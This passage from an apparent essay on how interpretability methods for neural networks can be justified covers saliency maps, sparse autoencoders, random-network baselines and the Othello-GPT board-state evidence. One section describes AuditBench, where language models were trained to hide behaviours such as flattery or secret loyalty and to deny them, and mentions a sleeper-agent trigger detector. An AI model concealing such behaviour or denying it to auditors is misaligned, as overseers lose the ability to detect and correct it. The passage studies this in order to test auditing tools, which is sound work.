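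Researchers can also apply integrated gradients to the hidden units, treating their activations as the input to the rest of the network. For the input (3, 1), with both units at 0 in the baseline, *a* and *b* get scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in network A, but 2 and −1 in network B. These scores do concern the internals, and are evidence that the output depends on the units. Researchers must still choose a baseline, which may be harder here because a trained network might never produce all-zero activations.

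The scores still don't show what *a* represents. The calculation uses the value of *a* and its effect on the output, but not the range of inputs that produce that value. To find out whether *a* responds to any positive *x₁* or only to values above 1, researchers would have to record *a* on inputs where *x₁* lies between 0 and 1.

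## Tests on networks whose answer is known in advance

Researchers might also justify an interpretability method by its track record. If a method is repeatedly right about networks whose workings we already know, that seems like a good reason to trust it on networks we don't understand. A long enough record might support all of the method's results, so researchers wouldn't have to justify each one separately.

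To build such a record, researchers need networks for which they already know the answer. They can give a network random weights, so that it has learned nothing, or plant something in a network and see whether the method finds it.

### Saliency maps of untrained networks

A saliency map shows the attribution score of each pixel in an image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random values, one layer at a time from the top down, until no learned weights remained. If the map hardly changes, it can't be evidence about the weights.

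In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it gave more than 95% of those images their shuffled labels, which it could do only by memorising them. A method that produces the same map for this network as for a normally trained one can't be explaining how images relate to their true labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to score regions of an image. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks the outlines in a picture without using a trained network. Such maps can look convincing because people expect the important pixels to be on the object.

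When integrated gradients was applied to a picture of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline can remain visible because each score depends partly on the pixel itself. Against a black baseline, black pixels always score 0, so a map of a white digit on a black background shows the digit's shape whatever the weights are.

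*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a good map of a trained network and a meaningless map of a random one may both highlight it. The experiments therefore used pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. For example, one network learned to name the shape in a picture and another learned to name the digit. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test. They highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. The earlier failure on one kind of image therefore doesn't show that guided backpropagation fails everywhere.

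### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels in the salmon that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The mistake was to test many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. If researchers test 10,000 voxels and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive, they should expect about ten.

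Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability methods can give seemingly meaningful results even on untrained networks. They gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations for each sentence. Several of the directions in which the activations varied most were significantly correlated with sentiment, and a probe predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. For other methods, they rely on earlier studies, including Adebayo and colleagues' work on saliency maps and research showing that some causal methods, which match parts of a network to the steps of a simpler algorithm, can find such matches in random networks.

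The comparison with the salmon is a little misleading for probes. The salmon's active voxels were flukes that should disappear in a second scan, whereas a probe that works on held-out sentences has found something that should recur, because even a random network gives different words different activations. Sentiment can be decoded from random BERT, as we would expect from Pimentel and colleagues' argument about information, but that doesn't mean the network has learned anything about sentiment. Méloux and colleagues also think the problem is more fundamental than in the salmon study, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same network.

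### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned set. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one recognisable concept. To check this, they often ask a language model to describe the texts that activate a direction, then test whether the description predicts which words in other texts activate it.

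*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. The interpretability scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in smaller ones. As a control, the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance. A network therefore didn't need to have learned anything to score high, but it did need to give a word the same vector each time.

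The directions in the trained network differed from those in the random copies, but the average score did not reflect this. In one random copy, a direction responded to the word "small", and the language model described it as responding to adjectives of size. A direction in the trained network responded to words such as "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic bodies. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of the trained network, while directions in the random copies tended to respond to only one or a few words.

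Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained networks. They note that in an earlier study of networks trained on chess games, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that chess differs from language in this respect because useful concepts in language often correspond to rare words, whereas a useful concept in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. How closely autoencoder results on a random network resemble those on a trained one may therefore depend on the subject.

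Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as it was and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, for example, they fixed all the directions at random and trained only the rest. They report these scores, where higher is better:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
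| Describing what activates each direction | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few directions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random autoencoders still learned a good deal, because the researchers trained their other parts. But if an autoencoder with random directions can score this well, a high score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has learned the directions the language model uses.

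### A statistical test against random networks

Méloux and colleagues propose a test that applies to any method that produces a score:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score.
2. Give the network random weights, apply the method again and record the new score.
3. Repeat the second step until there are *B* random networks.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (*B* + 1).

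If 7 of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the trained network ranks eighth out of 101, counting ties against it. If it were no different from the random networks, it would be equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of coming eighth or better would be 8/101. This gives *p* ≈ 0.08, which isn't significant by the usual standard of 0.05. The result would be significant if no more than 4 of the random networks scored at least as high as the trained one.

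Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three kinds of probe, each time with 20 random networks. Probes for sentiment did far better than guessing on every layer of trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better on any layer than probes on the random networks. Probes for parts of speech passed only on the middle layers. Probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model, passed on the final layers, even though the random networks kept the trained model's word vectors.

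With only 20 random networks, the test can easily miss a real difference. The smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer passes the 0.05 threshold only if the trained network beats all 20 there. If even one random network matches it, *p* rises to about 0.095. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that training made no difference, especially as the trained network's lead grew in the later layers. Twenty networks are also too few to correct for testing many layers at once, the problem illustrated by the salmon study. The simplest correction for 12 layers lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, which no layer can meet with fewer than 239 random networks.

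A small *p* supports the claim that training raised the score, but not that the network uses the property. Ravichander and colleagues' networks, for example, kept information about tense from their initial word vectors even when their task made it useless. A probe for tense would probably score higher on such a network than on fully random ones. The small *p* would correctly indicate that some earlier training had made tense easier to decode, even though the network didn't need tense for its task.

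A large *p* doesn't show that the network ignores the property either. A trained network may use information that random weights would also preserve, such as whether a review contains "wonderful". To find out whether it does, researchers need to intervene on the trained network.

The conclusion the test supports also depends on which weights are random. If all of them are, a small *p* shows only that something learned contributed to the score. If the word vectors keep their learned values, as in the experiment on places, a small *p* shows that the later layers contributed something too. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that researchers who don't state precisely what they want to measure may validate structure that is no different from a random baseline. The formula for *p* is the same for every network, but researchers have to choose random networks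 that suit their claim. The test then rules out one rival explanation of the score, as control tasks do for probes.

### Planted features and hidden behaviours

Testing a method on random networks can reveal false positives. To measure how often the method finds what a network does contain, researchers need to know the network's contents in advance.

Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of directions and the correct number to use at a time. A good autoencoder should recover the original 3,200 directions.

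When every direction was equally common, a kind of autoencoder called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds recovered almost none, and one of these closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, which is closer to what people find in language models, TopK's recovery fell to 43%. The other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common directions. Yet all four now reconstructed the activations about equally well, explaining around 71% of the variation. Reconstruction, the usual measure of quality, therefore couldn't distinguish an autoencoder that had found 43% of the directions from one that had found 7%.

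This experiment favoured autoencoders in one way, since the data really were sums of a few directions. But it may also have been too hard, because a real network needn't pack its features so tightly or arrange them at random. The recovery rates may therefore not carry over to language models, though the experiment does show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good recovery.

Other researchers plant whole behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator then tried to discover each model's hidden behaviour using different sets of tools.

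The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. These tools work by provoking the behaviour, so their success is not evidence that methods that examine activations work. Success also varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The behaviour was easier to discover in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations of it, and harder still to discover in models trained more thoroughly not to confess.

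If the training technique affects how easy a behaviour is to discover, a method's high score on one kind of planted behaviour may not carry over to another kind, or to a behaviour that nobody planted. The detector for "sleeper agents", for example, did very well on models that researchers had trained to respond to a trigger, but it may not do as well on models with other behaviours.

### Networks built from programs

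Some researchers specify the network's whole mechanism in advance. A tool called Tracr converts a short computer program directly into the weights of a transformer. The program might calculate what fraction of the preceding letters were *x*. Since the researchers have the program, they know which attention heads and other components carry out each step. These components and the connections between them are called a circuit, and a good method for discovering circuits should find them.

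However, Tracr's networks are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they never store features in overlapping directions, which trained networks are thought to do. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make more realistic networks that still had known circuits. They trained 85 small transformers to follow programs of this kind, and one more to follow a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had reported in a language model.

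The training relies on swapping activations between two inputs. Suppose a program adds two numbers and then doubles the sum. The sum is 3 for the input (1, 2) and 7 for (3, 4). If we run the program on (1, 2) but replace the sum with 7, the output should be 14 instead of 6. The researchers assign a component of the network to the sum, replace its activation on (1, 2) with its activation on (3, 4), and train the network until its output changes in the same way.

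Even then, components that the researchers haven't assigned to any step could still contribute to the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped these components' activations and penalised the network if its output changed. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on the validation data.

They then compared five methods of discovering circuits on these 16 networks. ACDC, which intervenes on one connection after another, did significantly better than three of the others and was statistically indistinguishable from the fourth, which applies integrated gradients to the connections. It beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off, with *p* ≈ 0.0004. A random ACDC score is higher than a random subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, on circuits that people had worked out by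 hand, hadn't found a clear difference between these two methods.

Tests on known circuits can settle comparisons that were previously unclear, but the resulting ranking of methods may partly reflect how the researchers made the networks. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because of the strict training, which may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. Those methods might do better on networks with ordinary gradients, which casts doubt on Gupta and colleagues' suggestion that methods that fail on their simple networks will also fail on large language models.

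Even the known answers are open to some doubt. When Gupta and colleagues replaced a component's activation with its average value, only components in the planted circuit affected the output. When they set activations to zero instead, some components outside the circuit also affected it. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, but add that many researchers consider setting activations to zero unreliable. They can guarantee that the network behaves like the program under the kind of swap they used in training.

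### From a track record to a new network

The argument from a track record has two premises. The first is that the method was usually right about a set of reference networks. The second is that the new network resembles the reference networks in the respects that affect whether the method works. If both are true, the method is probably right about the new network.

Statistics can help with the first premise. If a method gives the right answer on all 16 networks in a benchmark, its true error rate could still be as high as 17%, since a method with that error rate would get all 16 right about 5% of the time. If it were right on all 56 networks in a larger benchmark, its error rate could still be as high as about 5% by the same calculation. These calculations assume that the benchmark networks are a random sample of the networks we care about, and no benchmark of small transformers is a random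 sample of large language models.

Let *s* be the probability that the new network does resemble the reference networks in the relevant respects. Let *r* be the method's accuracy on networks that do, and *q* its accuracy on networks that don't. Then

P(right) = r × s + q × (1 − s).

If *r* = 0.95 and *s* = 0.5, the method's chance of being right is between 0.475 and 0.975, depending on *q*. A longer track record improves the estimate of *r* but not of *s* or *q*.

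Experiments with known answers show that it can be hard to guess which properties of a test affect its result. Recovery by TopK autoencoders fell from almost perfect to 43% when only the frequency of each direction changed. The results in *AuditBench* depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and those for saliency maps depended on how many objects were in the picture. We can control these properties in an experiment, but nobody has a list of an ordinary language model's true features, let alone how common each one is.

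Gupta and colleagues tested whether their networks resemble ordinarily trained ones. They ran ACDC on three versions of each network, one compiled by Tracr, one trained by their own method, and one trained in the ordinary way. They then disabled the components that ACDC had rejected and measured how accurate the networks still were. In all 11 cases they examined, the results for the ordinary networks correlated more closely with those for their own networks than with those for Tracr's. This is good evidence that their networks resemble ordinary ones more than Tracr's do, but only for small networks that each perform one task. Gupta and colleagues warn that results may differ for larger models, which do many things at once.

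Even with more realistic training, researchers could plant only mechanisms that someone can already describe in a benchmark network. A method that always looks for such a mechanism could therefore do very well on the benchmark, then wrongly report one in an ordinary network that works in a way nobody can describe. Random networks provide a partial check because they contain no planted mechanism, but they don't contain unfamiliar learned mechanisms either.

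A method's successes would be explained just as well by its being reliable only on small networks with tidy circuits as by its being generally reliable, so an explanationist cannot infer general reliability from the successes alone. To choose between these explanations, we need to know why the method works and whether the same conditions hold in other networks. Joshi and colleagues recommend a similar approach, treating the question as one of "transportability", the study of when a causal finding from one setting also applies in another. This approach also fits Norton's account, because the justification then rests on facts about the networks.

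### The comparison with scientific instruments

One could reply that this standard is too strict, because scientists calibrate instruments on known cases and then use them on unknown ones. A thermometer maker marks the mercury's level in melting ice and in boiling water, then divides the distance between the marks into equal steps. A nurse can then use the thermometer on a patient whose temperature isn't known. If calibration justifies that use, it should also justify using probes on networks whose answer isn't known.

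This is partly right, because requiring a known answer for every new network would make a method useful only where nobody needed it. But the thermometer is accurate between the two marks only because mercury expands almost evenly over that range. Mercury freezes below about −39 °C, so the thermometer stops working there however many correct readings it has given before, and we know this limit because we know how the thermometer works.

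Calibration therefore supports a general justification, but only within a limited range. The fact about mercury applies to every patient, so nobody has to justify each reading separately, but it doesn't apply at every temperature. Researchers could trust an interpretability method in the same way if they found a fact that explained its successes and held for a whole class of networks. For sparse autoencoders, such a fact would have to cover how common the features are, among other things. Until researchers know facts like these, they can't tell where a method stops being reliable.

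Researchers could train a copy of the language model under study to have a known behaviour, check whether the method finds it, and then apply the method to the original. The copy would have the same size and architecture and nearly the same history, so fewer differences could undermine the inference from the copy to the original. An important remaining difference is that the copy might store a planted behaviour differently from those it acquired in ordinary training. *AuditBench* gives some reason to worry about this, because it found variation between models trained on documents and models trained on demonstrations.

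## The board state in a network trained on Othello moves

Inference to the best explanation doesn't depend on a track record. An explanationist can accept a hypothesis if it explains everything researchers observe in a network and its rivals don't, even though nobody built the answer into the network beforehand. The most favourable example is probably Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. It was trained only on lists of moves, but many researchers think it keeps track of the board. Keeping track of the board would explain both what probes can decode from its activations and how its predictions change when researchers edit those activations.

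### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on a board of 64 squares, starting with two discs each in the centre. A player must put a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's own. The opponent's discs in that line then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which discs are black.

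In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each move was a token for a square, such as E3. They did not give the network the rules, the colours of the discs or the fact that the squares form a grid. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 championship games.

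On new games, the random-games network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To check that the network wasn't just memorizing games, Li and colleagues trained another version on random games that never began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time on games it could not have seen.

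### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes got wrong at the best layer. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship network | Random-games network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
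| One hidden layer | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

The probe's hidden layer hardly helped on the untrained network, so the probe's flexibility can't by itself explain the 1.7%. But training might have made the list of moves easier to recover from the activations, and the probe might have computed the board from that list. Mitchell raises this objection in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* and says it left her unimpressed by the probes.

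The edits are better evidence. Suppose Black opens at E3 and White replies at D3. White now has discs on D3, D4 and D5, and Black has discs on E3, E4 and E5. Black can move to C2, C3, C4, C5 or C6. If D4 were black instead, C4 would be illegal, but D2 and D6 would be legal. No real game can reach that second board, because White's move would have flipped nothing.

Li and colleagues made such a change inside the network by adjusting the activation at the latest move until the probe's output for the chosen square changed to the new colour. They repeated this at each later layer, because later layers partly restored the original board. If the network uses the state that the probe decodes, it should now stop predicting C4 and start predicting D2 and D6.

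An error was either a legal move on the edited board that the network left out or an illegal move that it included. On 1,000 boards that real games can reach, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

This result is much harder to explain as accidental damage than a drop in performance is. When Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from BERT, some of the drop could have come from damage to other information. Damage to Othello-GPT would make its predictions worse, but it wouldn't make them match the legal moves on a particular board that the network had never encountered. The edits also show that later layers use the information the probe finds, which addresses the worry behind Millière and Buckner's example of the letters in the pond.

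An edited board state meets even Harding's demanding condition that a representation must be able to be wrong. The edited state does not match the game in progress, but the rest of the network predicts moves as though it did.

Li and colleagues also used the edits to calculate attribution scores for squares of the board instead of moves in the list. They changed each square's state in turn and measured how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the random-games network, the highest-scoring squares were the ones that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares also scored highly, which makes sense because good players consider more than whether a move is legal.

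### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that Li and colleagues were wrong to conclude from the failure of linear probes that the network's representation of the board was essentially non-linear. They kept the same random-games network but changed the probe's labels from "black", "white" and "empty" to "mine", "yours" and "empty", depending on whose turn it was. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with at most 75.0% using the original labels.

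The reason is the same as in the example of two binary digits, where a linear probe couldn't detect whether the digits differed. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. If *c* is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

c = m × t.

A linear probe can add *m* and *t* but can't multiply them. If all four combinations are equally common, the best-fitting weights for *m* and *t* are both zero, so the probe predicts the colour no better than chance.

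This also explains why the original linear probes were 75.0% accurate. Averaged over a game, about 47% of squares are empty, so a probe that classified every empty square correctly and assigned colours to the discs at random would be right about 47 + 53/2 = 73.5% of the time. The network's activations contained a nearly perfect linear record of the board, but the original probes were trained to predict the colour of each disc.

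Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. People label the pieces black and white because those are the colours they see. The relative labels suit the network's task better because the same rule then determines the legal moves for both players.

The linear directions also made edits simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" on that square to the activation:

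h′ = h + αp,

where *p* is the direction and α sets the size of the change. This led to an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the more complicated method. Adding the direction for "empty" to erase a disc led to only 0.02.

These results persuaded Mitchell to reconsider, because a linear probe isn't powerful enough to compute the board from a list of moves. She and collaborators tried to disprove the findings and failed.

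Both sets of labels describe the same board, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between "mine" and the colour. The success of the linear probe is therefore mainly evidence about the format of the information. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves and switch players each turn, which is some further evidence that the network works with relative labels.

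### Statistics, local rules or a single model

The simplest rival explanation is that the network has learned surface statistics, meaning correlations between moves that don't reflect how the game works. The experiment with the missing opening rules out memorisation of games, but not subtler patterns. For example, if a disc has never been flipped, you can tell its colour from who played it.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper on baselines for probing, tests how much of the board such patterns can account for. Its most detailed baseline uses who played on each square and how long ago, but does not compute which discs flipped. Anything a probe can predict beyond this baseline must come from tracking flips. The paper concludes that the case for a world model is strongest when the probe uses relative labels.

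Nanda and colleagues also found more direct evidence that the network tracks flips. They trained a probe to detect which discs had changed colour on the latest move, then subtracted the probe's direction for one of those discs from the network's activation. If the network uses this information, it should predict moves as though the disc hadn't flipped. Measured against the legal moves on that board, its predictions had 0.486 errors on average, compared with 1.686 without the edit. Surface statistics don't explain why the edits work, though they could explain some of the legal predictions.

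*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) offers a more serious rival explanation. It argues that the network relies on many independent rules, each about a small part of the board. Under one rule, if someone has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error.

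The researchers found similar rules for choosing moves. Any of 1,036 arrangements of discs in a line can make a move legal, and for about three-quarters of these they found neurons in the middle layers that detected the arrangement almost perfectly. Switching off such a neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5% and hardly affected other moves. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves had been played, which helps because corners and edges are rarely legal early in a game.

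The local rules are compatible with the network having a representation of the board. Most of them either help to work out the board or use it to choose moves, which fits the two-step process described in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), where the network first updates the board and then predicts legal moves. The rules do count against the hypothesis that the network works out the board by one short, general procedure, although Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such a procedure operating alongside the rules.

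Readers of their post added two good reasons for caution. First, a short procedure can look like many unrelated checks when all its steps run in parallel, as they do in a circuit for adding numbers. Second, the obvious way to find the board is to update it after each move, which can take up to 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers and can't feed a finished board from one move back into the early layers at the next. Local rules may therefore be a sensible solution for such a network.

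A rival explanation is that the network uses rules that go straight from the list of moves to the legal moves, without the board. Nanda and colleagues found signs of this from about move 30, when the network often settled on the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. As the board fills up, any given empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough. But edits to the network's internal board still worked in this half of the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 for the original predictions. The network therefore seems to use the board throughout, and perhaps some shortcuts as well.

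Mitchell thinks a world model should also be abstract and easy to use, and she doubts that a network full of rules about particular squares could adapt to a 10-by-10 board. Her definition is reasonable, and nobody has shown that Othello-GPT satisfies it. But a network that can't play on a larger board can still represent the state of the 64 squares it was trained on.

### Tests of coherence

Predicting legal moves can be a weak test of whether a model tracks the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, but if the columns are 1,000 discs high, it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are seldom full.

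Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences of moves. Two openings that lead to the same board have the same legal continuations, so a coherent model should allow the same continuations after both. If two openings lead to different boards, the model should allow some continuations after one and not the other. They applied these tests to Li and colleagues' networks. In a further test, they replaced some of a network's moves with other legal ones and checked whether the network could still finish the game legally.

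| Test | Championship network | Random-games network |
|---|---|---|
| Same board: score for allowing the same continuations | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Different boards: share of distinguishing continuations recognised | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Share of games legal throughout, with 10% of moves replaced at random | 0.05 | 0.97 |

A perfect model would score 1 on every test. Overall, the paper concludes that models' implicit world models are far less coherent than they appear, but the random-games network that Nanda and colleagues studied passed all of these tests, and only the championship network failed. These results strengthen the case that the random-games network tracks the board.

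The championship network's score of zero may exaggerate its incoherence. Vafa and colleagues count a move as allowed if its probability exceeds 1%, and they treat a single disagreement in any of 30 sampled continuations as a failure. The random-games network gives all legal moves similar probabilities, usually well above 1%. A network trained on expert games should give bad moves very low probabilities, and small differences could push them across the threshold. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test without such a threshold. Still, the threshold can't explain why the championship network finished so few games legally after its moves were replaced.

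Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, and the results were even more worrying for probing. In a network trained on random routes, a linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection 99% of the time. But when two routes reached the same intersection and had the same destination, the network allowed the same continuations only about half the time. A probe can recover the true state almost perfectly even when the network often treats two routes to that state differently.

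*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks use the board when they learn something new. The researchers trained new networks on Othello games, then retrained them on small data sets that gave each board a random label of 0 or 1. If a network generalises in terms of the board, it should give the same output for different move sequences that lead to the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello did so 70.3% of the time, no more often than one that started from random weights (70.8%).

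The trained networks also tended to give the same answer for different boards that had the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues infer that these networks generalise in terms of legal next moves, not the board itself. This doesn't refute the earlier findings about Othello-GPT. The networks were different, and it is unclear how well they had learned the game, because the paper gives their rate of legal predictions as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another. A network may also use its representation of the board to predict moves without using it for unrelated tasks. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a network can use that representation to answer any question about the board.

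Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, returned to the original network and tested its response to illegal moves. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and playing out of turn. They also measured how far the activation moved from one turn to the next. A score based on this distance ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time.

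These findings do little to distinguish between the rival explanations. Any network that predicts legal moves well gives illegal ones a low probability, so its activations could reflect that a move was unexpected whether or not the network tracked the board. Cao and colleagues leave causal claims to future work.

### What the explanation depends on

An explanationist can make a strong case from this evidence. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the analogy of someone who hears legal Othello moves called out, then finds a grid of two kinds of seeds that shows the exact state of the game. The obvious explanation is that the caller uses the seeds to keep track of the board. If moving a seed changed the calls to match the new arrangement, any other explanation would be hard to take seriously.

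The hypothesis that Othello-GPT represents the board state explains why the network predicts legal moves in new games, why linear probes work when squares are labelled relative to the player whose turn it is, and why editing the represented board produces the right moves even when no legal game could reach that board. Rival hypotheses can explain some of these results, but only with ad hoc assumptions. For example, someone who thinks the network uses only surface statistics would have to explain why changing the activations along one square's direction makes the network predict the moves that would be legal if that square had changed.

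However, in 2022 the choice seemed to be between a linear representation of colours and a non-linear one, and the evidence favoured the non-linear one. The comparison left out a linear representation of "mine" and "yours". This error is a small-scale example of van Fraassen's bad lot. Researchers corrected it because Nanda thought of the missing explanation and the network was small enough to test it easily.

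Lipton's account of a lovely explanation would not have helped much either in determining how the network works out the board. A single, simple procedure would be a lovelier explanation than hundreds of overlapping rules, but the evidence so far favours the rules. An explanationist can rightly reply that we should judge explanations by all the evidence, including evidence from the neurons, but most of the justification then comes from what researchers know about this network.

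On the local reading, the inference is good because of three facts about Othello:

- The rules are known, and they say exactly how the moves determine the board and how the board and the turn determine the legal moves.
- Researchers can label every square correctly in as many games as they like.
- They can calculate which moves should become legal after an edit and check the network's answer square by square.

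The board hypothesis predicts that turning D4 black should make D2 and D6 legal, but we can derive such a precise prediction only because we know the rules of Othello. If we could say only that the edit should change the network's predictions somehow, many rival hypotheses would explain the result equally well.

Both readings support the same conclusion about the random-games network, but they lead to different advice about the next network. For example, an explanationist in 2022 might well have concluded that the championship network also tracked the board, since about 95% of its top predictions were legal and the best probe was right about 91% of the time. The later tests suggest that it tracks the board much less well. Its lower scores were some warning, but they didn't show how badly it would do when its moves were replaced.

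Someone following Norton would look for a fact that held for one network and not the other. In random games, the board and the turn determine the probability of every move, so nothing else in the list of moves helps predict the next one. In expert games, players' habits and standard openings also affect the next move. This difference may be the relevant fact, but the championship network was also trained on less than a hundredth as many games, and the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible. A fact like this is also much easier to identify after seeing the results.

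The Othello case fits Davey's view, in which a universal rule takes local facts as its inputs. Researchers had nearly all of these facts before they began.

### From board games to text

The inference carries over to other networks that play Othello. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in identifying the board without supervision, and very similar board features across the models. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" also work on networks trained on games with altered rules, though less well when one network learns several games.

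These results suggest that one justification can cover a class of networks that all learned a game with fixed rules and a board state that researchers can calculate. It doesn't follow that the justification covers a language model trained on ordinary text.

Suppose a story says that Anna left her keys in a drawer and Ben later moved them to his coat. A language model might have a representation, in Chalmers's sense, of where the keys are. Researchers could train a probe to find it and then edit it to represent the keys as still in the drawer. But there is no set of legal next words to compare with the model's output. Anna might look in the drawer next wherever the keys are, because she doesn't know that Ben moved them, or the story might not mention the keys again.

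The labels are also less certain for text. The moves in an Othello game determine the state of every square, but most texts leave most facts about the situation they describe open. Researchers have to choose which facts to probe for, and a model might organise the information differently, as Othello-GPT did with the colours. Nanda and colleagues had only a few sensible sets of labels to try, because the board has 64 squares with three possible states each, but nobody has a similar list for everything people write about.

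Restricted kinds of text are more like Othello than ordinary text is. Li and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas trained two language models further on artificial language tasks and found that the models' activations at least weakly encoded the state of the world that the text described. In tasks like these, researchers define the possible states in advance, so they can check a probe's answers and predict the effects of an edit.

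Vafa and colleagues' 2024 paper includes a test of this kind for general language models, which received clues about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further statements after both only about a fifth of the time. The best of the eight models did so about half the time. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. The test also measures only answers, so a model could represent the seating correctly and still reason about it incorrectly. Even so, the results show that solving a puzzle does not establish that a model tracks the possible arrangements consistently.

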